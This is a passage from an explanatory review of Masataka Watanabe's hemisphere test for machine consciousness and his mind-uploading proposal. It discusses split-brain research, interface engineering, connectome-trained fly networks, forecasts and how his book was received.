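A positive result would support the proposed law, but it would not show that the generative model was responsible. The machine would also have a brain's wiring and brain-like activity, so the experimenters would have to remove these features one at a time and repeat the test.

They would also have to rule out signals travelling by another route, because split-brain surgery leaves deeper connections between the two sides of the brain intact. De Haan and colleagues report that all the patients tested could detect and locate a flash anywhere in the visual field, even when answering in speech. A person in Watanabe's test might therefore sense something on the left without the machine. One control would be to switch the machine off. Another would be to feed it camera images of a scene that the person's own eyes could not see.

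A negative result would be harder to interpret and could not show that a machine lacks consciousness. The hypothesis might be wrong, but the network might also be badly trained, or the interface might not carry enough signals. The machine might even have a consciousness separate from the person's. If Sperry was right, the right hemisphere of a split-brain patient is conscious in this way, with visual experiences that the speaking hemisphere lacks.

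The number of connections may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because a machine might need only a fraction of the corpus callosum's natural fibres, provided they were the right ones. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* describes a patient, BT, whose surgeon left a small part of the back of the corpus callosum intact. On tasks that usually reveal a split brain, BT did as well as people whose corpus callosum was uncut.

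### One perceiver or two?

The first premise is in dispute. In *Split brain*, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) tested two patients whose scans confirmed that the corpus callosum was completely cut. Neither could compare pictures across the two halves of the visual field, which agrees with Sperry's findings. But they knew when something had appeared anywhere in the field, and they identified it far more often than chance. It made no difference whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in speech, even on trials where they felt confident. The researchers concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves a single conscious perceiver. In *Visual integration across fixation*, Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023) again concluded that conscious processes remain unified.

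Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, defend the older view. They argue that the hemispheres may have learned to pass each other hints (cross-cueing), for instance through tiny movements of the eyes or face. In a 1971 study, a patient, LB, could name numbers from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but took longer for larger numbers. He explained that he counted silently until one number "stood out". Volz and colleagues note that Pinto's team did not report reaction times for the experiments with spoken answers, which might have revealed something similar.

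They also cite evidence that the two hemispheres work independently. Split-brain patients searched a display about twice as fast when it was split evenly between the left and right sides, but people with intact brains searched no faster that way.

Discover magazine reported that both of Pinto's patients had their surgery decades earlier, and that the researchers acknowledged the hemispheres might since have found new ways to share information.

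Pinto and Volz both helped write the 2020 review, which concludes that the evidence is not enough to decide between one consciousness and two. Watanabe was therefore too confident when he told Research Features that "modern evidence" puts intact brains close to the split-brain arrangement.

If Pinto's team is right that a single perceiver survives the cutting of the corpus callosum, that perceiver may depend on deeper parts of the brain that the surgery spares. A machine hemisphere could then pass the test by supplying half of the picture to that perceiver without being conscious itself. Watanabe could reply that each hemisphere still produces its own half of the experience, even if both halves belong to one perceiver, but the split-brain results alone do not show this.

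If Volz's team is right, the first premise holds, but the second still needs support because two streams of consciousness after surgery do not show how the hemispheres shared the work beforehand. *Hemispheric disparity theory* goes further than Watanabe by treating the unity of the normal mind as only apparent. If that is correct, it is a problem for Watanabe too, because a person's impression of a whole visual field would be poor evidence that two streams had joined.

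### Could the living hemisphere produce the whole experience?

A cochlear implant turns sound into electrical signals and sends them to the auditory nerve. The user's brain produces the experience of hearing, so nobody concludes that the implant is conscious. A machine hemisphere might likewise send signals to the biological hemisphere without being conscious itself.

In *Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis*, Watanabe (2014) argues that his machine would differ from such devices because it would copy the natural connections between the hemispheres. He claims that with those connections, fine-grained experience could arise only if the machine itself produced it.

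He seems to think that the natural connections do not carry enough detail. In the early visual areas, the fibres connecting the hemispheres mostly serve a narrow strip down the middle of the visual field. Neurons in later areas respond to an object in much the same way even when its position or size changes. Their signals could convey to the left hemisphere that a face is on the left, but not exactly what it looks like.

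Recordings from monkeys make this less certain. Many neurons in the inferior temporal cortex respond to objects in both halves of the visual field. In 1977, Charles Gross, David Bender and Mortimer Mishkin found that cutting the main connections between the hemispheres stopped these neurons from responding to objects on their own side of the visual field. So in an intact brain, each hemisphere also receives a version of the other's half. In the same region, almost all neurons followed the monkeys' reports during rivalry. If visual experience depends on that region, the left hemisphere might produce some experience of the left half from the signals it receives.

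Watanabe can still appeal to the fine detail, but this leads to another problem. Suppose two patterns on the machine's side differ only in a detail that the interface does not transmit. If the person can say which pattern is there, the speaking hemisphere must have received the information somehow.

Watanabe saw this problem and accepted that, if the machine is conscious, the person should be able to tell some objects apart by experience even though what passes through the interface is not enough to distinguish them. He described this as "clearly violating the law of physics", but thought that it probably happens in ordinary brains too. He argued that people see and describe a unified scene although the hemispheres do not exchange all of its details.

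To explain how, he proposed that consciousness consists of chaotic fluctuations in neural activity, while the average activity supplies its content. In a chaotic system, a tiny change in one place soon affects the whole, so a detail seen by one hemisphere would alter the fluctuations in both. Recovering the detail from the fluctuations would require knowing the starting state of every neuron with infinite precision. Watanabe therefore argued that what crosses between the hemispheres is not information in the normal sense.

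This does not solve the problem. In the standard sense, which comes from the mathematician Claude Shannon, information has crossed whenever what happens on one side depends statistically on what happened on the other. If the person's answers reliably match the pattern, information has crossed, however hard it would be to decode.

A simpler explanation for how people describe a scene without a complete exchange between the hemispheres is that the hemispheres share details as they are needed. When a person is asked about an object on the left, the right hemisphere could send the answer then, and the person would never notice that the other details had stayed in the right hemisphere.

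Watanabe also described a version of the test for animals. Researchers would cut the connections between an animal's two living hemispheres and replace some of them with an artificial link that could filter out the fluctuations. If the animal could match objects across the two halves only when the fluctuations got through, he would count this as strong support for his hypothesis. This result would show that the fluctuations carry something the task requires, but not that they are consciousness.

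A more modest defence of the hemisphere test does not assume that any physical law is broken. If the living hemisphere lacks the detailed map needed to build a sharp picture of the left half of the visual field, a sharp picture there is more likely to come from the machine. The result would be evidence of consciousness in the machine, though not the proof Watanabe wants.

### Signals without experience

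Even if a biological right hemisphere produces its own half of the experience, a machine might send the same signals and experience nothing. The living hemisphere would receive the same input, so it would respond in the same way. The person would say "I can see the whole scene" and believe it. Other people could not learn from that report whether the machine is conscious.

Watanabe would answer that the person would know, because half of their view would be missing. Chalmers's argument about gradual replacement with chips supports him to some extent, because it depends on the claim that a healthy person could not plausibly be so wrong about their own experience.

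Such mistakes do happen, however. People with Anton syndrome are blind because of damage to the visual cortex but insist that they can see. Others lose half of their visual field after a stroke and do not notice. These patients have brain damage that may affect their judgement, and Watanabe could say that the living hemisphere in his test would be healthy. But unlike a stroke patient's brain, it would also receive signals indicating that nothing was wrong.

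The test also may not give anyone access to the machine's experience. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, lists privacy among the features that may be essential to consciousness. If it is, nobody could directly know another being's experience, however closely the two were connected. Watanabe's test could still work if the machine and the living hemisphere became a single subject. The person would then be observing their own enlarged experience, but would still have to work out which part of the system had produced it.

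### The cable and chip tests

Vilayanur Ramachandran and William Hirstein proposed a related idea in 1997. They imagined a colour-blind scientist who studies another person's colour vision. The scientist could learn everything about that person's brain from descriptions and still not know what the colours look like. They suggested skipping language and running a cable of nerve fibres from the colour areas of one brain to those of the other. The scientist might then see the colours directly, which would mean that experience is not private in principle.

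The people at both ends of this cable are conscious, so the proposal tests whether people can share an experience, not whether something is conscious. The scientist's own brain might also produce the colour from the incoming signals. Watanabe's test has the same uncertainty, which matters more there because the machine at one end may not be conscious.

Susan Schneider's chip test, from her book *Artificial You* (2019), is closer to Watanabe's. Surgeons would replace a small part of the brain involved in consciousness with a chip, and the person would report whether any experience had disappeared. If some experience had disappeared and better chips did not restore it, that kind of chip might be unable to support consciousness. If nothing changed, that kind of chip probably could.

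David Billy Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel objected in 2021 that the test would not persuade the people who need it, those who doubt that chips can support consciousness. A chip that works exactly like the neurons it replaces will lead to the same reports whether or not any experience is lost, so these people should doubt the reports too.

Watanabe's test has one advantage over Schneider's: it leaves a whole living hemisphere to judge the machine, whereas Schneider's chip might become part of the system the person uses to examine their own experience. But that hemisphere still has to rely on the machine's signals, so Udell and Schwitzgebel's objection applies to Watanabe's test too.

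### Watanabe on present AI

In *AI consciousness and neuroscientifically plausible “seamless” mind-uploading*, Watanabe (2023) wrote that AI was "probably not" conscious yet, but he expected that it would be at some point, given enough resources.

His own test could not easily check this answer, because a chatbot has no counterpart to the fibres that join the brain's two hemispheres, and there is no obvious way to connect one to half a brain. Other researchers disagree widely. Schwitzgebel notes that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2025 that AI systems were already conscious, while in a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, 25% expected conscious AI within ten years.

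In his 2024 article, Watanabe still treated conscious machines as something to be created, and proposed starting from the wiring of a dead person's brain.

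## From the test to mind uploading, and how the book was received

If a person passed the hemisphere test, part of their visual experience would already take place in a machine. Watanabe's plan for mind uploading, the transfer of a person's consciousness and memories to a machine, continues from that point. He told Research Features that he originally proposed the procedure as a test for machine consciousness.

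### The uploading procedure

The test replaces one hemisphere, but uploading requires machine versions of both:

1. Engineers build two machine hemispheres with a "neutral" consciousness, without personal memories.
2. While the person is alive, surgeons connect the living left hemisphere to a machine right hemisphere, and the living right hemisphere to a machine left hemisphere.
3. The person's memories gradually pass to the machines.
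4. The living hemispheres eventually die, and the person's experience continues in the machine hemispheres.
5. Engineers connect the two machine hemispheres to each other.

The transfer of memories relies on shared recall. The person remembers something, naturally or because a small electric current stimulates the brain. Since the living and machine hemispheres now share one consciousness, Watanabe expects the machine to recall the memory at the same time. The machine then stores it by imitating consolidation, the process by which a brain makes recent memories last.

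This could be slow and incomplete. Electrical stimulation does not reliably bring back memories. In 1963 Wilder Penfield and Phanor Perot reported that stimulating the temporal lobe during surgery produced memory-like experiences in only 40 of 520 patients. People also partly reconstruct a memory each time they recall it, so the machine would store the reconstruction, including its mistakes. People don't recall skills and habits as events, though the machine might learn some of them if the person practised while connected.

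Watanabe told Tada that an uploaded person could live in a virtual world or control an avatar in the real one. He himself would like to become a small box and travel into deep space. He also warned that a slight mistake in imitating the brain could produce an "evil consciousness", and thought that conscious machines should have to follow rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.

### Would the person survive?

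In the more familiar proposal for uploading, scientists preserve a brain after death, scan it in fine detail and run a simulation of it. Watanabe objects that the simulation would not be the person who died, even if it was conscious and had all their memories. Catherine Liang, one of six MIT researchers who discuss uploading in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, has a similar worry about copying a person's consciousness while the original dies.

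Watanabe's alternative follows the pattern of split-brain surgery. If Sperry was right, cutting the corpus callosum turns one stream of consciousness into two. Both continue from the original stream, and nobody dies. Watanabe argues that the death of the living hemispheres would be similar, because the person's consciousness would already extend into the machines and would continue there. MinD in a Device compares this to a stroke that destroys one hemisphere while the other lives on.

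The main objection is that branching may not be survival. Suppose surgeons disconnected the machines a week before the living brain died. For that week, a living person would exist alongside a machine with that person's memories, and the person would still be about to die, just like someone whose brain had been scanned and copied. In Watanabe's procedure the separation and the death happen together, so no living person is left behind. It is not obvious why this difference in timing should mean that the person survives.

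Also, if both streams have an equal claim to be the original person, they cannot both be that person, because they are not the same as each other. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit discussed such a case, in which surgeons transplant each half of someone's brain into a different body. He concluded that the original person is neither of the two people who wake up, but that dividing in this way is about as good as surviving. In his view, what matters is the continuity of memories, intentions and character, which he called Relation R.

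Parfit's answer helps Watanabe by implying that an upload could preserve what matters even if it is not strictly the same person. But Parfit also thought that any reliable cause of psychological continuity would do, including a machine that scans a person and builds a replica, so scanning a preserved brain could be as good as Watanabe's procedure. To defend the advantage he claims for his procedure, Watanabe has to argue that an unbroken stream of experience matters in itself. Dreamless sleep and general anaesthesia seem to break that stream, yet people survive both. He could reply that the same brain persists through them, but uploading ends with the loss of the brain.

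Shunsuke Sasaki, a student in his laboratory, is working on this question. The University of Tokyo lists several of Sasaki's 2026 conference presentations, including "Fission and the Fear of Death" and one on what counts as the right kind of cause for Relation R. Sasaki uses an interventionist account of causation, in which one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second.

The procedure may also divide the person well before the living brain dies. Once surgeons have cut the fibres between the living hemispheres and connected each hemisphere to a machine, there could be two streams of consciousness, each half living and half machine. The interface could prevent this if it also relayed signals between the living hemispheres. But if Pinto's team is right that a split-brain patient remains a single perceiver, deeper parts of the brain may be responsible, and those would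 die with the rest of the body.

Watanabe's procedure has one clear advantage over scanning a dead brain. If the hemisphere test works, the person can find out beforehand whether the machine supports experience. But they could test this only while the machine was connected to a living hemisphere, so they could not check whether it would still be conscious on its own.

### The brain-machine interface

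The corpus callosum and two much smaller fibre bundles, the anterior and posterior commissures, would have to carry the signals between the living and machine hemispheres. Watanabe proposes cutting all three and inserting a flat chip with a grid of electrodes on both sides. The chip would use CMOS, the technology in ordinary processors and camera sensors. A coating of biological tissue would help the cut axons, the long fibres that carry neurons' signals, grow onto the chip and attach to it. According to his University of Tokyo faculty page, the chip could then read from and write to every axon independently.

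He prefers this to placing electrodes among the neurons because of an experiment by Mark Histed, Vincent Bonin and Clay Reid, published in *Neuron* in 2009. They passed weak currents through a fine electrode in the cortex of living animals and used a microscope to see which neurons became active. The active neurons were thinly scattered, and some were millimetres away. If the current had simply activated the nearest cells, they would have formed a small ball around the tip. The current was triggering axons that passed close to the tip, many of them from distant neurons. Moving the tip by about 30 thousandths of a millimetre activated a largely different set of cells.

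An experimenter using such an electrode therefore cannot choose which neurons to activate. In Watanabe's design, each electrode would instead connect to a particular axon. He concludes that his interface is "likely the only plausible method" for a brain to communicate adequately with a machine. This claim is too strong, because optogenetics, which his own group used in mice, also lets experimenters choose which types of neurons to activate, and newer versions can target individual cells. Optogenetic methods require genetic changes to the neurons, and both they and his chip are far from ready for a whole human brain.

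The corpus callosum has roughly 200 million axons. Neuralink's implant, which surgeons first placed in a person in January 2024, has 1,024 electrodes, or about one for every 195,000 axons. A CMOS chip that Columbia University researchers described in 2025 has 65,536 electrodes but can record from only 1,024 at a time. Even if every electrode could record at once, there would be one for about every 3,000 axons.

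Heat may be a harder problem than fitting enough electrodes on a chip. The corpus callosum has a cross-section of about 6.5 square centimetres, which leaves each axon a square roughly 1.8 thousandths of a millimetre wide. Some phone cameras have 200 million light detectors, each smaller than that. But an electrode also needs circuits to amplify very faint signals and deliver current, and 200 million sets of these would produce heat inside the brain. The case of the patient BT suggests, though, that far fewer connections might be enough.

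The axons present a more basic difficulty. Cut axons in the adult brain and spinal cord barely regrow on their own. The tissue coating could help, since Samuel David and Albert Aguayo showed in rats in 1981 that such axons can grow a long way through a piece of nerve grafted from elsewhere in the body. However, an axon survives only on the side of the cut still attached to its cell body. The living left hemisphere would keep the axons that carry its own signals out, so the chip could read those signals. The axons that used to bring signals in belong to neurons in the right hemisphere, so their cut ends in the left would die.

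To write to the left hemisphere, the chip would need a replacement for those incoming axons. Stimulating the outgoing axons would send impulses backwards to the neurons that normally transmit, not directly to those that normally receive. One possible solution is to put living neurons on the chip and let them grow axons into the brain, but the new axons would have to find the right targets.

### Building the machine hemisphere

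Watanabe told Research Features that the hardware could be ready "in a decade or so" if all goes well, and that the greater challenge would be getting the simulated network to behave like a mammal's brain. It would be a spiking neural network, whose simulated neurons send brief all-or-nothing pulses, as real neurons do. Many AI systems instead use neurons that output a continuous number. MinD in a Device considered realistic pulses essential for connecting a machine to a brain.

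In his 2024 article, Watanabe starts from the wiring of a dead person's brain. To obtain it, researchers would cut the brain into very thin slices, image them with an electron microscope and combine the images into a three-dimensional map of the connections. This does not conflict with his objection to scanning the dead, because the map would provide only a general template. The memories would come later, from the living person who wanted to be uploaded.

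Such a map shows which neurons connect but not precisely how strongly they affect each other. Watanabe would start from it and find the strengths by training the network, for example on a lifetime's worth of video.

An extra step like this is necessary. Researchers have long had a complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, but they have not managed to reproduce its brain activity on a computer. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that this shows a wiring diagram does not contain enough information. Deng's solution is to also record the chemical properties of each connection and image the whole animal as it behaves. Watanabe hopes that training can provide much of what the diagram leaves out.

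His laboratory has begun testing this approach on the part of the fruit fly's brain that processes vision. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues had already built a network from the fly's wiring and trained it to calculate how things were moving in a video. According to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, the models correctly identified the fly's T4 and T5 neurons as motion detectors. But the researchers gave the network the correct answers during training, which a real fly doesn't get. Kai (2025), who has worked with Watanabe's group, called this "essentially a 'cheat'".

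Watanabe's group wanted its two fly networks to learn from visual input alone. In *Training the Drosophila Connectome as an Autoencoder*, Nishiura, Toyoda and Watanabe (2025) reported that the autoencoder's T4 and T5 cells came to respond most strongly to particular directions of motion, as they do in the fly. The same researchers described the predictive network in *Unsupervised Future-Predictive Learning in the Connectome-Constrained Drosophila Optical Lobe* (2025). Kai modelled the calculation of the network's errors on predictive coding, which is close to the generative model in Watanabe's theory. A similar project, *Developing a digital twin of the Drosophila optical lobe* (2025), used the wiring of the entire right optic lobe. Its network could reconstruct visual input, but the deeper neurons were only moderately active.

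These projects apply the 2024 plan on a small scale, with real wiring, trained connection strengths and a comparison with real neurons. Even if two groups of cells respond correctly, the rest of the network may be wrong, because many combinations of connection strengths can produce similar results. Lappalainen's network also predicted that neurons outside the T4 and T5 groups respond to motion, a prediction experimenters would have to check in living flies.

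A human brain is also far larger, with about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's roughly 140,000. Mapping the fly's brain took hundreds of scientists six years, with help from AI tools and volunteers. The McGovern Institute reports an estimate that mapping a mouse's brain will take another 10 to 15 years.

### How long it might take

Watanabe and his company have usually given a timeline of about twenty years for mind uploading. Dobromir Rahnev, a neuroscientist who studies perception, said in Georgia Tech's *Can You Upload a Human Mind Into a Computer?* (2025) that he expects it to happen one day but would be "shocked" if it worked within a century.

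| Source | Forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| MinD in a Device, 2019 | Uploading within 20 years | By 2039 |
| OIST lecture, 2020 | Uploading in 20 years | About 2040 |
| Research Features, 2022 | Hardware ready in about a decade, if all goes well | About 2032 |
| Tada, 2022 | Interface within 20 years, as a hope | By 2042 |
| Georgia Tech, 2025 | Not within 100 years, possibly within 200 | 2125 to 2225 |

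Watanabe's two statements from 2022 are about the equipment rather than a completed upload, and they differ by about ten years. The 2019 forecast comes from a press release about raising money, so the company had a reason to be optimistic.

Rahnev thinks a complete map of the human brain may be possible in a few decades, but he mainly has doubts about what comes afterwards. Neurons constantly adjust how they work, and nobody knows how much of this detail a simulation needs. An uploaded mind would also need very accurate simulated senses, because even small distortions could harm it. By using training, Watanabe might avoid measuring every neuron, but he would still have to decide which details to simulate. Better tools could shorten both forecasts. Jeffrey Brown, another of the MIT researchers, is building AI agents to map brains faster.

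### The company

Watanabe co-founded MinD in a Device on 28 December 2018 with Tsubasa Nakamura, a former Toyota project manager who became its chief executive. Watanabe was the technical adviser. In March 2019 the company announced an investment from Tomy Kamada, a co-founder of the software company ACCESS, who joined the board. The company also named Fujitsu and Nagoya University as partners. It planned to start with commercial AI and work towards mind uploading.

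Little public information is available about what followed. StartupBlink's *MinD in a Device*, a directory entry, lists one to ten employees and no funding total. It describes the company's aim as developing devices that improve mental performance and does not mention uploading. Such directories are often out of date, so the entry is weak evidence of what the company does now.

### Reception and later books

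Springer calls the Japanese original "a best-seller in popular neuroscience" in a marketing description on Bookshare (2022), an online library for people with reading disabilities, but gives no sales figures. MinD in a Device wrote that the book had received "high praise", but it was promoting its co-founder. Published reviews of the Japanese edition are hard to find, and sales alone would not show what other scientists think of the argument.

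Much of the English coverage is promotional too. On its University of Tokyo website, Watanabe's laboratory calls the Research Features piece "a commercial article". Research Pod's *Are we on the verge of uploading human consciousness?* is an audio version with largely the same wording. Both present Watanabe as believing that uploading is close, though they acknowledge that his work is still theoretical. Tada's interview appeared on a website that promotes *Dragon Ball*. These pieces are useful sources for Watanabe's own account of his ideas, but they contain no critical assessment of it.

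The book has had a clearer academic influence on a Japanese ethics research project, although Watanabe is one of the project's leaders. *Dystopia Ethics*, a project summary from Japan's education and science ministry (MEXT), reproduces the English edition's illustration of uploading. The philosopher Koji Ota of the University of Tsukuba heads the project, which the government is funding from 2024 to 2026. It examines direct communication between brains, growing human tissue and transferring consciousness to machines, all of which could blur the boundaries of the self. Watanabe's group studies whether a person's identity and consciousness would continue through an upload, and Sasaki has presented work on survival and death at the project's meetings.

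Watanabe has continued to write for general readers in Japanese. The University of Tokyo lists 意識の脳科学 ("The Brain Science of Consciousness", 2024) and 意識の不思議 ("The Wonder of Consciousness", 2025). In 2025, Hayakawa published 意識はどこからやってくるのか ("Where Does Consciousness Come From?"), a dialogue between Watanabe and the philosopher of mind Yukihiro Nobuhara.
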